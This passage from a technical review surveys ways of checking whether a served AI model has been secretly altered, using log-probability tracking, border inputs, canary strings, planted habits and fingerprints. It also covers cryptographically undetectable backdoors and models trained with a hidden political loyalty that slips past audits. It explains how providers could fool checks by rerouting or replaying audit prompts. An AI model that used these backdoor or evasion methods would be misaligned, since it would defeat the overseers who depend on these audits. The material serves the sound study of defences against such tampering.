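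The list of 50 tokens works only if the provider samples from the top 50 tokens or fewer. When the server chose from the top 100 instead, the intact model failed 11.2% of single-prompt checks. Bai and colleagues report a lower rate, 2.8%, for five prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their rule, which flags a model if any one prompt fails, because adding prompts should then produce more false alarms.

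Some of the same researchers tried to separate tampering from a change of temperature. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, use the fact that temperature can change a model's token probabilities in only one way:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $p_i$ is a token's original probability, $q_i$ is its new one, and $\beta$ depends on the temperature. If three tokens start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and $\beta$ is 2, they end up with about 78%, 20% and 2%. A lower temperature could explain those figures. It couldn't explain 30%, 60% and 10%, because changing the temperature never reorders the tokens. The method detected up to 98.8% of cases of very light fine-tuning with five prompts.

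### Log probabilities for the letter "x"

ESF and RESF need the model's weights to prepare their prompts, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone it trusts, can make them. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues show that an outsider can do without special prompts if the API returns log probabilities. Fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts the log probabilities slightly for almost any prompt. Their method, log probability tracking, therefore sends just the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply:

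1. The auditor sends "x" several times, ten in most of the tests, and records the log probabilities of the top tokens. Some time later, the auditor does the same again.
2. For each token, the auditor averages the log probabilities within each batch. If a token is missing from one reply, the auditor uses the lowest value in that reply, because the true value can't be higher.
3. The auditor calculates the average difference between the two batches:

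$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

4. The auditor shuffles the replies between the batches many times, as in Model Equality Testing, and counts how often chance alone gives a difference at least as large.

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two batches. If two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in the first batch, and −0.60 and −1.00 in the second, $S$ is 0.15. Averaging reduces the noise in individual values, which fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. If single values typically vary by 0.1, the average of ten independent values varies by only about 0.03.

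To see how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from almost identical to badly damaged. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, using one conversation per step. Others had some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. They applied the benchmark to five open models, producing 290 altered copies.

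They scored each method by AUC, the measure that Li and colleagues used for spotting evaluations. Guessing scores 0.5. AUC here is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. The share of changes a method detects depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept, so an AUC of 0.915 doesn't mean that the method detects 91.5% of changes.

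| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking is clearly more sensitive than Model Equality Testing and about a thousand times cheaper. Its lead in sensitivity over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its advantage over them is mostly its lower price.

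All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. LoRA moves a model much less than ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. ESF's five prompts detected LoRA at least 99.8% of the time, but in that test Bai and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples at ten times the learning rate, so their copies had probably moved much further from the originals.

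### Prompts where two tokens tie

Many APIs don't return log probabilities, so in 2026 Chauvin and colleagues proposed a method that needs only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. Such ties are fairly common in practice, though they would almost never happen in exact arithmetic, because models round their numbers and small variations between runs can tip a near-tie either way.

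At a temperature close to zero, a model nearly always outputs its most likely token, so a slight change to the weights usually doesn't change the answer. But suppose two tokens are tied for most likely, and a change to the weights puts one logit ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, and an auditor would need a very large number of samples to detect this. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%.

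Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. With only two tokens in play, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token, $T$ is the temperature, and $g$ measures how fast the change to the weights pushes the two logits apart. The table gives the result for a $g$ of 1.

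| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | About $10^{-40}$ |

As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without bound if the tokens tie and falls to zero if one leads. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. They prove that it holds for almost every direction of change in the weights, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how someone might change them.

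The B3IT method sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. It then samples each of those prompts 50 times as a baseline. To check the model later, the auditor sends the same prompts a few more times and compares the answers with the baseline.

### How often a tie gives a false alarm

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a token appears in the baseline but not in the new answers, or the other way round. If the model chooses evenly among its tied tokens, Chauvin and colleagues prove a limit for each kind of error:

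$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_2}\right]$$

$$P(\text{missed change}) \le p_1^{\,n_1}\, p_2^{\,n_2}$$

$k$ is the number of tied tokens, $n_1$ is the number of baseline samples and $n_2$ is the number of new samples. In the second formula, $p_1$ is the share of the original model's tied tokens that the changed model also outputs, and $p_2$ is the share of the changed model's tokens that the original model also outputs.

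If two tokens are tied and the auditor has 50 baseline samples, the baseline almost certainly contains both tokens. A false alarm then happens when all the new answers are the same. The chance of that is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%, with three new samples and 0.8% with eight. The auditor misses a change that puts one token permanently ahead only if all 50 baseline samples were that token, which has a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

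A 25% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, and adding prompts raises it further if a single failure triggers the alarm. With five prompts sampled three times each, an unchanged model would trigger it 76% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how far the frequencies of the new answers are from the baseline for each prompt, then average over the five prompts. An unchanged model repeats the same answer in all three samples of every prompt only about once in 1,024 checks, whereas a model that has lost all five ties does so every time.

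In theory, 15 samples of a single prompt would give even fewer false alarms. But a real change may leave that prompt's tie intact, and in the experiments, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT often detected even a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87.

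### Changes on live services

Both methods are cheap enough to run on commercial services for months. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of these changes involved models with published weights, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change.

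The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

In the later study, the team searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, serving 78 models, for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so an auditor has to search each endpoint separately. In the monitoring experiment, this preparation cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

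Before this search, they had checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set of 93 once a day for 23 days. They counted eight endpoints as changed, meaning that the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed from it for at least as long.

Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, Together began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. Anyone who had evaluated the older model and hadn't read the changelog was now relying on a different one. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had announced a redirect for that model on 23 January, so Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the other two providers made a similar swap. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

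### Harmless updates

A fragile mark reacts the same way to a harmless update as to a backdoor. Sensitive samples can't distinguish the two, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so the customer has to make new ones after each legitimate update. Log probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new serving software either. In one of its 37 alarms, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how the software converts tokens into text.

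Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a first alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation. At around one per endpoint per year, alarms would be rare enough that overseers could rerun a safety evaluation after each one. This would also be appropriate after an honest update, since the old evaluation covered a model that the endpoint no longer serves.

Another option is a semi-fragile watermark. Gao and colleagues describe one from 2024 that tolerates light operations such as pruning but breaks when someone plants a backdoor. Its designers have to decide in advance which changes are harmless. Gao and colleagues note that the right settings are hard to find and vary by case. Overseers might disagree with the designers' choices, because compression can affect the behaviour the overseers evaluated.

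Log probability tracking and B3IT normally look at only the first token, so they could miss a change that shortens answers by making the model more likely to stop. They would probably detect a line added to the system prompt, since the model reads it before the "x", but TinyChange doesn't test this because it contains only changes to weights. It also doesn't test the case where a provider sends only some requests to a different model.

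Both methods take their baseline from the served system, so they can't detect tampering that happened before the baseline was taken. Sensitive samples and ESF avoid this problem because the customer or developer prepares them from a trusted copy of the weights.

### Prompts that stand out

ESF's prompts look very unlike normal text. Bai and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less probable. Ordinary passages scored about 20 and the optimised prompts about 5.6 million. When the researchers required the prompts to stay closer to natural language, perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate also fell, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. They argue that cloud platforms mostly screen for harmful or private content, not unnatural text. That may be true of honest platforms, but a provider hiding a change to the model would have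 good reason to screen for unnatural prompts too.

A provider could also easily notice a user who sends one letter every hour and asks for one token back. It could then forward those requests to the genuine model, or store that model's old log probabilities and keep returning them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Auditors can make their requests less conspicuous by using longer prompts. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked at least as well as the single letter "x" and would still be cheap.

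Providers can also obstruct such checks without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Amazon's Bedrock hides the reasoning of two other OpenAI models, so B3IT had no access to the first token they produced.

Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when prompts leak by giving an attacker half of theirs. The attacker altered the model while training it to keep its old answers to the leaked prompts. Individual leaked prompts eventually detected nothing, while the secret half lost only a little of its detection power. ESF produced 500 prompts for each model, so an overseer can discard each one after use. Border inputs may be too scarce for that, because some endpoints yielded only one or two, though others yielded more than a hundred.

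## Canaries planted to reveal leaks and undisclosed training

Canaries are planted items that reveal leaks and changes. They are named after the birds that coal miners used to take underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. Overseers can find border inputs in a model already in service, but they have to plant a canary before the event it is meant to reveal.

People use the word "canary" for three different things. A unique string in a text can show whether a developer trained a model on that text. A decoy, such as a fake password, triggers an alert when someone uses it. A behavioural canary is a habit that a model acquires only if somebody trains it on marked material. *CANARY* (2026) also uses the name, but for a tool that looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's internal states and doesn't rely on anything planted.

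### The BIG-bench string

In 2022, the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, put the same long hexadecimal string in its files. They wanted developers to exclude any document containing the string from their training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill being tested. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, notes that such a string also lets a benchmark's creators find out who trained on their questions.

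A model without a search tool can recite a long random string only if the string was in its training data. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. It is harder to tell what else they were trained on. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out that the string can also appear in other posts. Google chooses not to filter by the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that its filter looks for the benchmark questions themselves, so it should catch copies that lack the string.

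*AgentFairBench* (2026) tries to distinguish ordinary contamination from a leak by putting the same string in its public files and in every item of a private question set. If a model recites the string and the model's developers never had access to the public files, the private set has leaked. It would be very hard to establish that a developer never collected a public file. A separate string for the private set would avoid this problem.

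A widely copied canary string is of little use to overseers who want to know which model is answering, because models from at least three companies can recite the one from BIG-bench.

### Measuring memorisation

A model may have memorised a string without ever reciting it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a more sensitive measure called exposure. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data, then ranked all the nine-digit numbers that could have been in the sentence by how probable the model found them. The formula is

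$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible canaries, here one billion, and the rank is the planted number's place in the list.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 (no memorisation) | 1.0 |

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was about 30. The model assigned it roughly 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But asking the model to complete the sentence would not have revealed the planted number, because it starts with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0.

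Larger training sets dilute a canary. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which learned from billions of word sequences. Even when they inserted a canary 10,000 times, its exposure reached only 10.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still applies the measure to fine-tuned models because it can detect slight memorisation when the generated text contains no trace of the secret. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities. An auditor who sees only text should at least ask more than once. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), some models got the end of a memorised code wrong when they always chose the most probable token, but produced most or all of the codes correctly within a few random samples.

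### Decoys

A security team can leave a fake API key in a file next to a model's weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so an attempt to log in with it is strong evidence that somebody has been reading files they shouldn't. The attempt doesn't show whether the intruder copied or altered the weights, but it would give overseers a good reason to check the model again. An intruder who never tries the key won't be detected this way.

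Some security tools similarly add a decoy phrase, or canary word, to the system prompt and watch for it in the model's replies. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found that models sometimes revealed their instructions but left out the canary word. One tool had enclosed the word in symbols that mark comments in code, and the model apparently didn't treat it as part of the instructions.

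In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) use canaries to measure how well a system protects private examples in its prompt. They add a canary to the examples in a random half of the runs, question the model, and guess from its output whether the canary was there. Their accuracy ranges from 50% when they detect no leak to 100% when the leak is complete. Random hexadecimal strings were more dependable canaries than rare words or false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west.

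### Marked documents and a trained habit

Many AI companies say that by default they don't train on documents that business customers upload. Customers can't check this, and planting a string in a document may not reveal the training if the company uses reinforcement learning. In this training, the company logs conversations and users' ratings of them, trains a "reward model" to predict the ratings, and adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This teaches the language model which answers people prefer, but does little to make it memorise the documents.

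Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, therefore plant a preference. Their audit has five steps:

1. The auditor uploads a document with a marker near the beginning, consisting of the words "Protocol Marker" and some random characters.
2. The auditor asks a question about the document and adds an instruction: if the document contains the marker, insert a certain pattern after the first clause of the answer.
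3. The auditor rates the answers, slightly favouring those that contain the pattern when the marker is present.
4. If the company trains on the documents, the reward model learns to prefer the pattern when it sees the marker. The language model then picks up a weaker form of the same preference.
5. The auditor later takes new documents, makes a copy of each with the marker added, and compares how probable the pattern is in answers to the same question about both versions.

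The audit score is the average difference in log probability:

$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}, q, y) - \log p(m \mid d, q, y)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the pattern, $d$ is the document, $q$ is the question, and $y$ is the part of the answer before the point where the pattern would appear. A score above zero means the marker makes the pattern more probable.

The Google researchers simulated companies that broke the promise and companies that kept it by removing the documents before training. They used two small models, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and marked 1% of the training examples. For each of two sets of documents, they trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without, then chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the honest companies.

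| Task | Cheating companies detected | 5–95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 67% | 33–77% |
| Summarising meetings | 60% | 43–71% |

A conventional canary, a string of ten random tokens in the document, detected only 10% of the cheating companies, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The habit was very faint. In the first task, the average score was about 0.08, so the marker made the pattern only about 8% more probable. Most of the reward model's preference did not carry over to the language model. Meaningless strings of capital letters, such as ZXYPRKLMQST, worked best. Emoji were less effective, and repeated punctuation had only a weak effect. The signal weakened when the researchers marked 0.5% of the examples and almost vanished at 0.1%.

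Marking 1% is feasible for a determined auditor, because companies use far less data for this stage than for pre-training. OpenAI used about 31,000 examples for one early model, so 1% would be 310. But they would have to get through the company's own filtering, which the experiments don't simulate.

An accusation based on this test would also need other evidence. If half of all companies cheated, 87% of those flagged in the first task would be guilty, but if only 5% cheated, about 26% of those flagged would be. The auditor of a real service also has no honestly trained copies to use in choosing the threshold. They could perhaps compare the marker with similar markers they had never uploaded, as Carlini and colleagues compare a planted number with the alternatives.

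Overseers could use the same method to detect undisclosed retraining. If they uploaded marked documents after their evaluation and the habit later appeared, the model answering them would have different weights from the one they evaluated. The method would not detect retraining that didn't use their documents.

### A habit whose loss would signal retraining

A developer could also train a harmless habit into the model before the evaluation and treat its disappearance as a warning. For example, the model might learn to end its answer with an old-fashioned farewell whenever somebody mentions a certain invented town. The overseers would mention the town every week. If the farewell stopped, they would suspect that somebody had retrained or replaced the model.

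This is only a proposal. It uses the same mechanism as question-and-answer fingerprints but relies on the model losing the planted behaviour. The available experiments mostly come from researchers who wanted such behaviour to last or wanted to remove it. These experiments measure how often the behaviour survives, which is only part of what overseers would need to know before relying on its loss as an alarm.

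Planted behaviors vary widely in how well they survive fine-tuning. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four models to give a fixed identity string when a trigger appeared in the system prompt. All four gave the string whenever the trigger appeared and never without it. The researchers also planted other harmless behaviors, most of which survived further training on ordinary instructions, though further training on code weakened some. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their planted fingerprints after fine-tuning on either of two public datasets.

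Other planted behaviours are easily lost. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on clean data, a simple trigger never worked in one small model and worked less than 5% of the time in another. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues planted a second behaviour on top of an existing one in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, which erased the first behaviour about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the first behaviour persisted or weakened, or its trigger set off the second behaviour instead.

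An alarm that missed 44% of retraining would be poor protection on its own, and the miss rate might be higher or lower for a real tamperer's training. Whether the model loses the habit also depends on how the new training interacts with it, and not necessarily on how dangerous that training is. A programming update might remove the farewell, while a change that made the model deceptive might not.

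### Quantised copies

Planted behaviour usually survives quantisation. *CTCC* reports that backdoor-type fingerprints barely changed at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, and *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found the same for a code spread over a model's answers to many questions. Testing for planted behaviour would therefore probably not reveal that a provider had switched to a quantised copy.

*From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes a fingerprint that accepts several planted answers to each question. For one question, an answer that had accounted for nearly 40% of successful checks disappeared after 4-bit quantisation, and another answer replaced it. An overseer watching only for the first answer would have had a false alarm.

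In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), no planted response survived rounding the weights to 4 bits, and the results at 8 bits were mixed. This is limited evidence that rounding removes planted responses, because only three of the six models in the main test had reproduced the response exactly before rounding. The method also rounded all the weights in each matrix to just 15 evenly spaced values, which is cruder than the usual ways of making a 4-bit model. The paper doesn't claim that the rounded models were still useful.

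### Habits that pass from teacher to student

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. A provider might distil the intended model into a smaller one and serve that instead. If the student inherited the planted habit, it would pass the overseers' check.

A student model can inherit a teacher's general tendencies even from answers unrelated to those tendencies. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in order to meet a goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and smaller models from other developers or earlier generations were trained on each copy's correct answers. When tested later, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful option 59% of the time, compared with 31% for a student of the other teacher. Preference training, which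 teaches a model to favour some answers over others, then made the students avoid harm more often but did not eliminate the original teacher's influence. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made them avoid harm less often. The teacher's influence was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and one of that model's students showed hardly any.

Student models can also pick up habits from their teacher that no one planted. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduced grammatical patterns typical of their own teacher.

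Developers can mark a teacher's text so that its students inherit the mark. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a secret key and the two preceding tokens to put half of the vocabulary on a "green list". The list changes as the text goes on. The teacher slightly favours green tokens, and a student that learns from its text acquires a weaker version of the same bias. The developer checks a suspected student at $n$ points in a text and calculates

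$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

where $g$ is the share of green tokens. If 55% of 1,000 tokens are green, $p$ is about 0.7%, so a model that had never learned from the teacher would rarely produce such a result.

The method favours green tokens that are already probable under a stand-in for the student model, because a student learns those more easily. On mathematics problems, it gave a $p$-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older method that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. The evidence weakened as the share of marked text in the student's training data fell.

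A mark has to be learnable to survive distillation. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. A mark that looked like ordinary random variation did not pass to student models, where detection was no better than chance. A repeated pattern did pass, with AUC scores of 0.74 to 0.87, but it is less well hidden.

Model owners want marks that student models inherit, because these help prove that someone copied the model. Overseers checking whether a student has replaced the teacher would do better with a habit that needs a rare secret trigger. If the trigger never came up while the provider collected the teacher's answers, the student would probably not learn the habit, and its absence would expose the substitution. This isn't certain, since Tang and Yen cite earlier work in which specially constructed backdoors survived distillation.

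### Once the canary is known

A canary string helps honest developers avoid training on a text, but a dishonest one can delete the string and train on the rest. Secret canaries can also be recognised. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used a secret key to choose a different factual question for each session, such as the capital of Japan. An attacker without the key still identified 38% to 60% of the questions, because they were short and factual. A provider that recognised the question about the invented town could send it to the original model.

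Another risk is that someone accidentally posts the town and the farewell online and a later model learns the connection from its training data, as models may have learned the BIG-bench string from discussions of it. A provider could also give a cheaper model the same connection right away by putting the rule in its system prompt.

A tamperer who had the logs could also train the habit back in, as with question-and-answer fingerprints. On two of their four models, Li, Zhao and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 examples with the trigger to plant a habit that worked nearly every time. A few months of weekly checks could therefore give a tamperer enough examples.

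## Tampering that tests miss

The hardest tampering to detect is a backdoor whose trigger only the tamperer knows. An overseer could send the model a million prompts and see nothing wrong. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a tamperer can hide a backdoor so well that no practical test would find it.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

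The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key.

If the bank can only send inputs and read answers, the company can hide its tampering with digital signatures made using its secret key. It adds a small circuit to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.

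This works for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Collecting other people's altered applications doesn't help the bank either, because each signature is valid for only one message.

However, a bank that inspects the model's weights may well notice the circuit. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to discover this way.

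### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a much stronger result, in which the bank has all the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. It applies to a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. The first layer of such a model consists of random numbers that training never changes, and training sets only the weights $w_i$ in the sum

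$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

where $x$ is the input, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers for feature $i$.

The company runs the agreed training on the agreed data but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. These $g_i$ look like ordinary noise, but multiplying any of them by the secret key gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If two features contribute 0.7 and −0.2, the total is 0.5 and the model approves the loan. With the key added, they contribute −0.7 and 0.2, so the total is −0.5 and the model refuses it.

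An efficient test that detected the altered random numbers would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

With the Fourier backdoor, but not the signature version, anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

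### Working code and a stronger theorem

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version with two standard Python libraries. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its answers, and a better choice of one parameter raised this to 99.8%. A random key reversed about half, as expected by chance.

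Six statistical checks of the weights and answers found no difference between the two models. This is weak evidence that nobody could find one. The inputs had at most 128 numbers, which may be too few for the lattice problem to be hard, and the researchers didn't try an auditor who adapts each query to earlier answers. They also note that using one key repeatedly could leave a pattern in the input logs, even if the model shows no sign of tampering.

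Someone with unlimited computing power could still detect the 2022 backdoors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove this limitation for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the later layers must not stretch or squeeze distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. They then prove that

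$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}) \lesssim \sqrt{m/n}$$

for any test whatever, leaving aside logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the limit is about 0.1. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models would then flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one uses a key $z$ that changes an input a great deal but leaves the output almost the same, so $M(x+z) \approx M(x)$. A trainer could use it to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one to a screening system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find two such different inputs with nearly the same output. The 2022 Fourier backdoor gives its owner no comparable advantage, because an outsider can find inputs that work even better than those made with the key.

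### The same secret as proof of authorship

If only the trainer can find a pair of inputs with nearly matching outputs, the trainer can also use the pair to prove who trained the model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can then send the model $z$ and a list of zeros and check that the outputs nearly match. Bogdanov and colleagues add that a zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer prove authorship repeatedly without revealing $z$.

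This would suit an owner tracing a stolen copy, because a thief couldn't tell whether the model was marked. It would help overseers much less. The match arises in the first layer, so the proof would probably still work if somebody retrained all the later layers. An overseer who accepts the proof also has to accept that the developer holds a secret for manipulating the model, since the proof and the backdoor are the same thing.

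### Do the theorems apply to language models?

Companies don't train language models the way these proofs require. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and it extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. Researchers have also designed undetectable backdoors for language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works, but this remains impractical. Another design for language models prevents any efficient auditor, even one who has the weights, from triggering the backdoor, though it doesn't fully hide that something is there.

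Most language-model backdoors that researchers study come from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which gives the tamperer less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor can't have a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the training fails for both. In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights, attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

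But before an incident, a defender usually has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, and it leaves open whether the defender could detect that a backdoor exists.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

A tamperer may go beyond training a fixed reply to a fixed phrase and give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly advances a particular person's interests. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models from the versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged harmful action when a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

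The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models while giving the auditor more and more information. They used five static methods, which send prepared prompts: questioning the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private reasoning, prompting it without the chat format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation too.

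| What the auditor knows | Detection rate of the static methods |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activating condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| Both | Not counted as an audit |

Each method produced only 30 answers per model at each level, so 17% means five answers, and a single result of 0% could occur with a true rate of up to about 10%. Together, the zeros are more convincing because they cover every method and every size at the first three levels.

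Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations, didn't bring out the loyalty at those levels either. When given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations under the same prompting, so an auditor that pushes hard enough may flag an unaltered model as tampered with.

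An auditor who suspects a loyalty could test one candidate after another and compare the results. But testing 100 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations per model.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The monitor also missed some, since a sample of 100 at 12.5% should contain about 12 poisoned conversations and only five got the top rating. Other research has shown that an attacker can make poisoned data look innocuous.

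### Why a single step of fine-tuning is easier to detect

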